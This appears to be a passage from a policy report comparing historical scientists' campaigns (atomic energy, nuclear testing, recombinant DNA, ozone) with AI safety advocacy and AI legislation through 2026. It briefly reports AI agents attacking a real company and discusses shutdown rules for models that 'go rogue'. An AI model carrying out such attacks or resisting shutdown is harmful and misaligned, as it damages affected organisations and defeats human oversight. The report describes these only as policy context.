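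Scientists who reassure the public also risk losing credibility. AI progressed in mathematics much faster than AI researchers had forecast in 2023, so anyone who had told the public to expect decades of slow progress in mathematics had reason to worry about their credibility.

Amodei's remark that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is the recent warning most easily misremembered as a failed prediction. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, his critics will probably call his warning a false alarm. He could have made that dispute less likely by giving a probability and saying what would change it.

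## What did earlier campaigns by scientists achieve?

Scientists' earlier campaigns over atomic energy, nuclear testing, genetic engineering and the ozone layer are old enough for historians to have judged the results. Each won part of what the scientists wanted. The campaigns did best when a few organisations controlled the technology and could accept a limit without giving up much that they valued, which is only partly true of AI.

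### The atomic bomb and the Atomic Energy Act

In June 1945 seven scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, tried to prevent a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and that if no agreement was possible, it would start an arms race that the United States would benefit from delaying.

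A month later the physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven, wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago also signed. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, so it could not have influenced their decision. Secrecy also prevented the scientists from appealing to the public. A public appeal might not have helped, because more than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing in polls taken days afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Once More Into the Breach*.

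Many of the same scientists won a political fight over control of atomic energy within a year. In October 1945 the government backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let military officers help run atomic energy and punished scientists severely for sharing information. The House committee allowed one day of hearings. Scientists formed a federation with a small office and one secretary, and gained the support of trade unions, farmers and women's organisations. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, representatives from the project's four main sites met senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act instead, which put a civilian commission in charge.

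In the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz credits the scientists and the public support they attracted. The order of events supports her view. The committee added a second day of hearings after the scientists protested, Truman changed his mind after they testified, and a physicist who had opposed the first bill advised the Senate committee that wrote its replacement.

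The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes to the bill added heavy penalties for sharing nuclear secrets, and that from the 1950s the military gained custody of nearly all nuclear weapons. The scientists had also wanted international control of atomic energy, which the Cold War made virtually impossible.

### Nuclear testing

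Fallout, the radioactive material that nuclear explosions spread, made nuclear weapons a danger to people far from any war. In 1954 an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation helped to kill one of them. By 1959 radioactive strontium-90 was present in wheat and milk. Children born in St Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much of it in their teeth as those born in 1950, according to a study described by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

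In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling wrote *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World*, which asked for an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "to be out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by 9,235 scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine.

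The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that a year later 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. The historian Lawrence Wittner considers public concern a key factor in the moratorium (*Looking Back*). But *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes other causes too. The Soviet Union had already stopped on its own, which put pressure on the Americans, and experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests.

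The moratorium collapsed in 1961, and talks on a permanent ban stalled over how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three. In 1963 the three governments banned all tests except those underground. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* adds that Khrushchev was ready to agree once Soviet scientists showed they could improve weapons by testing underground.

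Kennedy also had strategic motives, above all to stop more countries, especially China, from getting nuclear weapons. But campaigners influenced the diplomacy directly. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-chaired the main American group against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also proposed the conciliatory speech that restarted the talks. One of Kennedy's aides later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed the speech.

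Public fear was probably a large part of why governments wanted a treaty, and military interests kept it from going further. The treaty stopped most fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race continued. Public interest then fell sharply. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16% did in 1965. A partial success can therefore remove the visible harm that made people care about a larger danger, although easing tension between the superpowers also contributed to the decline.

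The historian Paul Rubinson is more pessimistic about the scientists' influence. In *Containing science*, he argues that the US government consistently defeated their dissent during the Cold War by questioning their loyalty, promoting scientists who favoured nuclear weapons and adopting some of the critics' arguments. His book *Redefining Science* (2016) adds that officials dismissed moral objections as "emotional", so many scientists raised only technical ones.

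### Genetic engineering

Biologists restrained themselves before their research had harmed anyone. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz gave it up (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

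By 1974 researchers had moved genes between species. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to make sure researchers got guidelines.

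They got all of this within two years. Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute held its 2017 meeting on AI, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. The NIH guidelines of July 1976 assigned each type of experiment a level of laboratory security and a type of bacterium. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the rules by withholding funding.

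Of the four cases, this one shows a causal effect most clearly, because the scientists made specific requests and the people who could grant them did so quickly. The danger turned out to be minimal, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", as quoted in the magazine Distillations. But nobody could have known in 1974 how small the danger was, and most research was delayed only briefly.

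A more serious criticism is that the scientists kept the public out. Journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, but Brandt (2025) writes in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* that it took place largely behind closed doors and narrowed a long debate about the future of humanity to one about laboratory safety. Berg, quoted in *Trust in Science*, later recalled a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent. Yi adds that commercial interests were already involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

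The meeting did not reassure the public either. Time's *Doomsday* describes the frightening headlines that followed. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Biologists then campaigned against regulation. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that New York's governor vetoed a restrictive bill after lobbying by biologists such as Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter. A bill to create a federal commission failed in Congress.

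### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. That September Molina and Rowland called for a ban.

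Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap alternatives already existed, but refrigerators and industry continued to use CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later strengthened the treaty to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

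Scholars disagree about why governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987. Peter Haas, who popularised the idea of epistemic communities, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the science was still uncertain in 1987, and that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped officials present caution as the sensible response. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise profit in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). DuPont expected to sell more expensive substitutes once governments restricted CFCs, and worldwide limits would also bind its foreign competitors.

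These explanations are compatible. The warning gave DuPont its only reason to replace a profitable product, and the prospect of substitutes probably shortened its resistance. The substitutes for use in refrigeration were not ready in 1987, but DuPont had said it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. The treaty therefore helped to produce the alternatives that made complying with it affordable.

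The United States also had little to lose by going first. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion but bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

| Condition | Civilian control, 1946 | Test ban, 1963 | Genetic engineering, 1974–76 | Ozone, 1987 | AI, 2026 |
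|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Broad, but Robert Oppenheimer backed the first bill | No, some prominent physicists wanted more tests | Broad on a temporary halt | Growing | On more safety research, but not on a slowdown |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Fallout in milk and teeth | None | The Antarctic ozone hole | Attacks by AI agents, with little damage so far |
| Narrow demand | Yes | Only after governments dropped underground tests | Yes | Yes | An incident register is narrow, a ban on superintelligence is not |
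| Cheap alternative | A civilian agency | Underground tests | Safer laboratories and bacteria | Substitute chemicals | Existing models, for some purposes |
| Few actors to coordinate | One government | Three governments | Laboratories that mostly relied on one funder | A few large producers | A few leading companies, but in rival countries |

Every case involved a cheap alternative and a small number of decision-makers. Expert agreement and visible harm helped, but each was missing in at least one case. This gives AI campaigners some hope, because they do not have to convince skeptics such as Yann LeCun before governments can act. It also suggests that campaigners should worry more about what companies and governments would have to give up.

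An alternative to the restricted technology is hardest to find under a ban on superintelligence. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, hospitals and offices could keep using current models. But a company that hopes to automate most human work, or a government that expects a military advantage, would have no substitute for the more powerful system. Containment rules are closer to the genetic engineering case, since developers could continue their research under safer conditions.

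Biologists in 1974 also depended on public money, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own, so a government cannot control them by withholding grants. It would need a law or control over the supply of advanced chips. The test ban suggests that compliance would also be hard to check. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but not every small one underground. Training an AI model is more like an underground test, because outsiders may be able to see a large data centre without knowing what its computers are doing.

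*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for AI from a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also concluded that technical experts can matter a great deal if they understand politics.

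Others reject the nuclear comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that governments cannot restrict AI the way they restrict bomb materials, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. Andrew Ng's comparison with the electric motor implies that a general-purpose technology should not have a single set of controls. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban on ordinary AI would last, but weaker objections to rules for the most expensive training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Even those rules would become harder to enforce as costs fall.

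### Forgotten failures and a false alarm

The four campaigns are a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that led to a law or treaty better than those that officials ignored. A list drawn from successes can mislead. Szilard's petition failed even though it made a narrow request, only one man had to agree, and an alternative existed. A fairer study would collect every public warning that scientists issued over several decades and check whether the conditions in the table were more common among the successes than the failures.

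Scientists have also raised alarms that proved badly exaggerated. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed far fewer people than that, and food production grew faster than the population as farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich had extrapolated one trend and underestimated how people would respond to it. Some forecasts about AI could fail in the same way, if developers solve safety problems faster than the forecasters expect.

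Fear of overpopulation, which many experts besides Ehrlich encouraged, lent support to coercive policies. India sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure from officials. India's programme began before Ehrlich's book was published, so the book did not cause it. Still, the episode limits Huw Price's argument that society loses little by taking an unfounded danger seriously. The moratorium on genetic engineering delayed some experiments by months, whereas most of those sterilised in India could not undo the operation. A pause in AI development would be easier to reverse, but if it delayed a cure, lifting it would not help patients who had already died.

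## Has advocacy changed AI law and policy?

Scientists' advocacy has changed some AI policies, and in a few cases officials' words show it. Britain's prime minister quoted the extinction statement when he announced an AI safety institute in 2023, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI follows a report that academics wrote for the governor. The evidence that scientists changed policy through public pressure is weaker. AI became an issue in the November 2026 American elections, but the campaigns were mostly about the cost of living and data centres, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI.

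### The Bletchley summit and what survived of it

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 7 June, eight days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first global summit on AI safety, which he hosted at Bletchley Park in November. Also in June, he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had urged AI companies in the *Financial Times* to slow down, to run a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. On 26 October he quoted the CAIS statement in his speech announcing the AI Safety Institute.

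These facts show that the warning reached the prime minister and he used it to justify a decision, but the claim that it caused the decision is only an inference. He had announced the taskforce before the statement appeared, and had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement. A summit also gave Britain an international role it might have wanted anyway.

At Bletchley in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A photograph in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) shows Yoshua Bengio there with several company heads and Amba Kak, who has criticised industry leaders' warnings. The host government also asked Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. Later governments treated the declaration and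 the report very differently.

| Product of 2023 | What later governments did |
|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | Renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it more work on crime and national security. It still tests models. |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It still tests models. |
| President Biden's executive order, which made developers of the largest models report safety tests | President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. |
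| International AI Safety Report | Continued it, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The United States declined to back the second. |
| Global summits | Held more in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. |

Governments mostly kept the measures that gave them information. Staff who can test a model's ability to write cyberattacks are useful to officials who care about national security, whatever those officials think about the risk of human extinction. The American reporting duty burdened companies, and because a president had created it by executive order, the next president could end it by signing another.

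The International AI Safety Report recommends no laws, so it is hard to trace any to it. Bengio had a more direct influence on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which shows companies how to comply with the AI Act. He chaired one of the expert groups that drafted its safety chapter. His influence on the text is documented, although hundreds of companies and campaign groups also commented on the drafts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

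### California's SB 1047

California has the best-documented case, because scientists campaigned openly on both sides of a specific bill and its drafts are public. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, with the political arm of CAIS as one of its sponsors. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

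Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a letter that August, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Its opponents included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose database of labelled pictures, ImageNet, helped start the modern AI boom. Li argued in *Fortune* that developers cannot foresee every misuse of a model, and that requiring them to be able to shut models down would deter people from building on open models, which universities depend on. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also campaigned against the bill.

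Opponents of the bill influenced other politicians. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, praised Li's expertise in her statement against it. Wiener also weakened the bill in August, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. He credited Anthropic's suggestions for some of the changes. The legislature then passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

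Scientists' part in the veto is harder to establish. Newsom wrote that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. His second point resembles Ng's view that laws should regulate applications. Earlier that month, Newsom had also said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source AI, which was close to Li's argument. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill too, often for the same reasons, so nobody can tell from the arguments who influenced him. His objection about size cannot have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later covers only very large models.

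### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop better rules, together with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers. They took no position on any particular bill.

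Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. In July he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was following the experts' report. Newsom also cited the report when he signed the bill on 29 September. The changes to the bill and the politicians' own explanations suggest that the experts influenced the law.

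| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy |
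| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

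SB 53 mostly requires companies to tell the state what they are doing about catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state hold them responsible for doing too little. Li and her colleagues therefore influenced the replacement more than Hinton and his did. But the supporters of SB 1047 brought the subject to the governor's attention. He commissioned the report when he rejected their bill, and he would have had much less reason to do so if there had been no bill. It is plausible that California would then have had no such law in 2025, since no other governor had signed one by then.

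Companies' earlier commitments also made SB 53 easier to pass. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and the new law made publishing them mandatory. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it matched what the company already did. Lawmakers continued to cut the bill even after the experts' report, and a late amendment removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

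A month after the report, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were among 20 scholars who made a similar case in the journal *Science*. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), they wanted disclosure of how companies reduce risks, incentives for outside testing before release, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, warned that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. To avoid this, the scholars proposed policies that would produce evidence, such as making companies disclose more. The article appeared three weeks after Wiener's July amendments, so it cannot have caused them. It spread the ideas in the California report more widely, but no later law can clearly be traced to it.

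### New York and Illinois

Hinton and Bengio also supported New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. Hochul named California's law as her model, so the experts' report indirectly influenced New York as well. The act takes effect in January 2027.

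Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 1047, which failed two years earlier, also included them. The Hugging Face incident is unlikely to have prompted the Illinois law, because the incident was disclosed in July and the state's legislature usually finishes its bills by the end of May.

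California has since returned to stricter measures. In September 2026 Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. In November the state released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The shutdown proposal resembles a duty in the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Unlike the Illinois law, these steps came after the summer's incidents and warnings, and by then Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate.

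### Attempts to block state laws

The industry's allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final move against the ban, was mainly concerned about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Amodei had also argued against it, but politicians defending their states' powers and groups worried about immediate harms probably did more to defeat it than warnings about extinction.

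In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not deter Illinois or New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act that month. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then proposed the FRONTIER Act, a federal law on frontier AI that would override some state rules. In November 2026 Trahan released a version that would set minimum federal rules, which states could exceed.

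Trahan also added a new category of catastrophic risk to her draft, from AI that trains better versions of itself. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that two weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. The July staff letter and Amodei's essay had warned about the same process. Advocates could have prompted a change this specific, but that remains an inference unless Trahan or her staff explain where the idea came from.

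### Washington's response to the calls for a slowdown

Trump rejected the September calls within two days. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)). On 29 September he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration announced its voluntary accord with AI companies the same day. The vice president praised its preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026)).

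His administration then began to study the danger. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that a "Super Intelligence Force" would coordinate federal AI policy. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that, at its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked the Pentagon's technology chief to set up incident reporting.

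An official report on risks that the president had called a hoax a month earlier is a small but real change. Scientists and company heads had asked for incident reporting, but so had many others, and the Hugging Face attack was an obvious reason to want it. The news came only three days after 400 scientists asked for an international incident register, so their letter probably didn't prompt it. Republicans in Congress were also changing their positions. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for AI, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

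A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before releasing such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

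Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported Sanders's plan on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, so the essay did not give him the idea. Sanders also went further than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which would lift a ban once scientists and the public agreed. But scientists had already made a ban a familiar demand, and Sanders hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues the week before he introduced the bill. The briefing shows that the experts had access to him, but their influence on the bill's text is an inference.

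### Campaign money

Both sides also tried to change who sits in Congress through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main group opposed to strict regulation, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from investors such as Marc Andreessen and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Hashim and Irwin found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

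According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), industry-backed groups focused on AI had spent $27.9 million on federal races by 6 November, while groups that favour safety rules or oppose the power of AI companies had spent $44.4 million. Besides scientists and volunteers, the safety side had corporate backing from Anthropic, which had given $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main pro-safety network. An often-quoted figure of $250 million in industry spending combines AI with cryptocurrency, which accounted for about $170 million.

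Both sides can make their results look better than they were. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, points out that the largest crypto super PAC claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, but won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. On the safety side, Gage notes that two groups critical of AI companies set out to defeat 11 candidates and all 11 lost, but in a landslide many of them might have lost anyway.

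Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other in the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The candidate it backed, Senator Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had run advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline", so the industry's money may have helped to supply the attack. One race in such an unusual year cannot show whether that mattered. The money may still affect Congress if members come to fear the industry less, as several commentators expect.

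### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and analysts disagreed about AI's part in the victory. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed part of the victory to voters' anger about AI or data centres. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to a surprise win in a New Jersey district. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that AI had not decided votes outside some local contests.

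Much of the disagreement comes from the questions pollsters asked. The table combines figures from Gage with figures from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026), Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Poll | What voters told the pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
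| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

Voters can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors, so the low figures probably understate AI's influence and the 56% probably overstates it. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for their party, which suggests that party loyalty mattered more to them.

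Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the next day had records in favour of accelerating AI. This doesn't show that those records contributed to their defeats, because a similar share of the Republicans who won may have had them too. Newsweek rated the average Republican in Congress as leaning towards support for data centres. A fair test would compare the losers with Republicans who kept their seats in equally close districts.

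Reason argued that data centres mattered, but also reported that Democrats who focused their advertising on them tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributed this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with little to set them apart. Democrats in the hardest races may also have been the most willing to try the message.

Local ballot measures give the clearest evidence of what voters wanted, because they settled one question at a time. Mills reported that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41. The places that voted had already had a dispute over a data centre, so they don't represent the country, but the result leaves little doubt that people there opposed data centres. Their reasons are less clear. Residents complained about electricity bills and water, and a local ban sets no rules for how a company should test its models.

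Some campaigns used scientists' warnings. An advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, cited Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). More often, candidates attacked their opponents over tax breaks for data centres. Hashim and colleagues found references to AI and data centres in the national Democrats' suggested messages for almost half of the key House races. Campaigns evidently believed that the subject could win votes, but they mostly focused on household bills.

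The election could change AI law even if AI was not the issue that decided it. Hashim expects Congress to pass tougher safety standards early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and they disagree among themselves about what to pass.

### How officials respond to opinion on AI

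Support for government regulation of AI rose among local US elected officials of both parties between 2022 and 2023. It rose much more among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured regulation by 2023. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The second survey came soon after the pause letter, and the extinction statement appeared while it was under way. But ChatGPT had also come out between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot separate the possible causes. Many of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives scientists an opportunity to advise them.

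National parties moved more slowly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment that tested political messages about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Without any message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic speech about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

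The speeches did not mobilise people. Optimistic and balanced speeches made participants about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and only about 3% of all participants signed one. The speeches also brought people with opposite views of AI closer together. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties had avoided AI because they look for issues that divide voters and mobilise their own supporters. The speeches were about the economy, so the results may not apply to warnings about extinction.

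By autumn 2026 that reluctance had faded. Governors of both parties became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and several possible presidential candidates published plans for regulating AI. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, thought the governors were responding to public resistance, but he had not seen their private polls. Politicians may also have been copying each other or reacting to the summer's incidents. The timing suggests that they respond to even long-held public opinion once the issue seems likely to affect votes.

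### Rival explanations

Incidents largely explain why officials moved so quickly in autumn 2026. The federal task force and California's new proposals all came after AI agents had attacked a real company. But incidents cannot explain the British institute, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which came months or years earlier, when officials had little to rely on except new products and experts' predictions.

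Lobbying best explains how much the laws shrank. In both California and New York, the ban on releasing dangerous models was gone before a governor signed anything, but duties to publish information remained. Companies had fought hardest against measures that could delay a product or make them liable. Some scientists had also opposed those measures, and only records of private meetings could show whether they or the companies influenced the governors more.

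Trump cites competition with China as his reason for refusing a slowdown. That concern matters more to federal officials than to state officials, who do not conduct foreign policy. It does not rule out every limit, and AI safety was on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in September. An agreement with China would remove the main objection to slowing down.

Worries about jobs and electricity prices explain the votes against data centres better than scientists' warnings do, because people can see their power bills. But the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Newsweek panel that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties about AI. If he is right, the warnings helped produce a backlash against data centres that few of the scientists had asked for.
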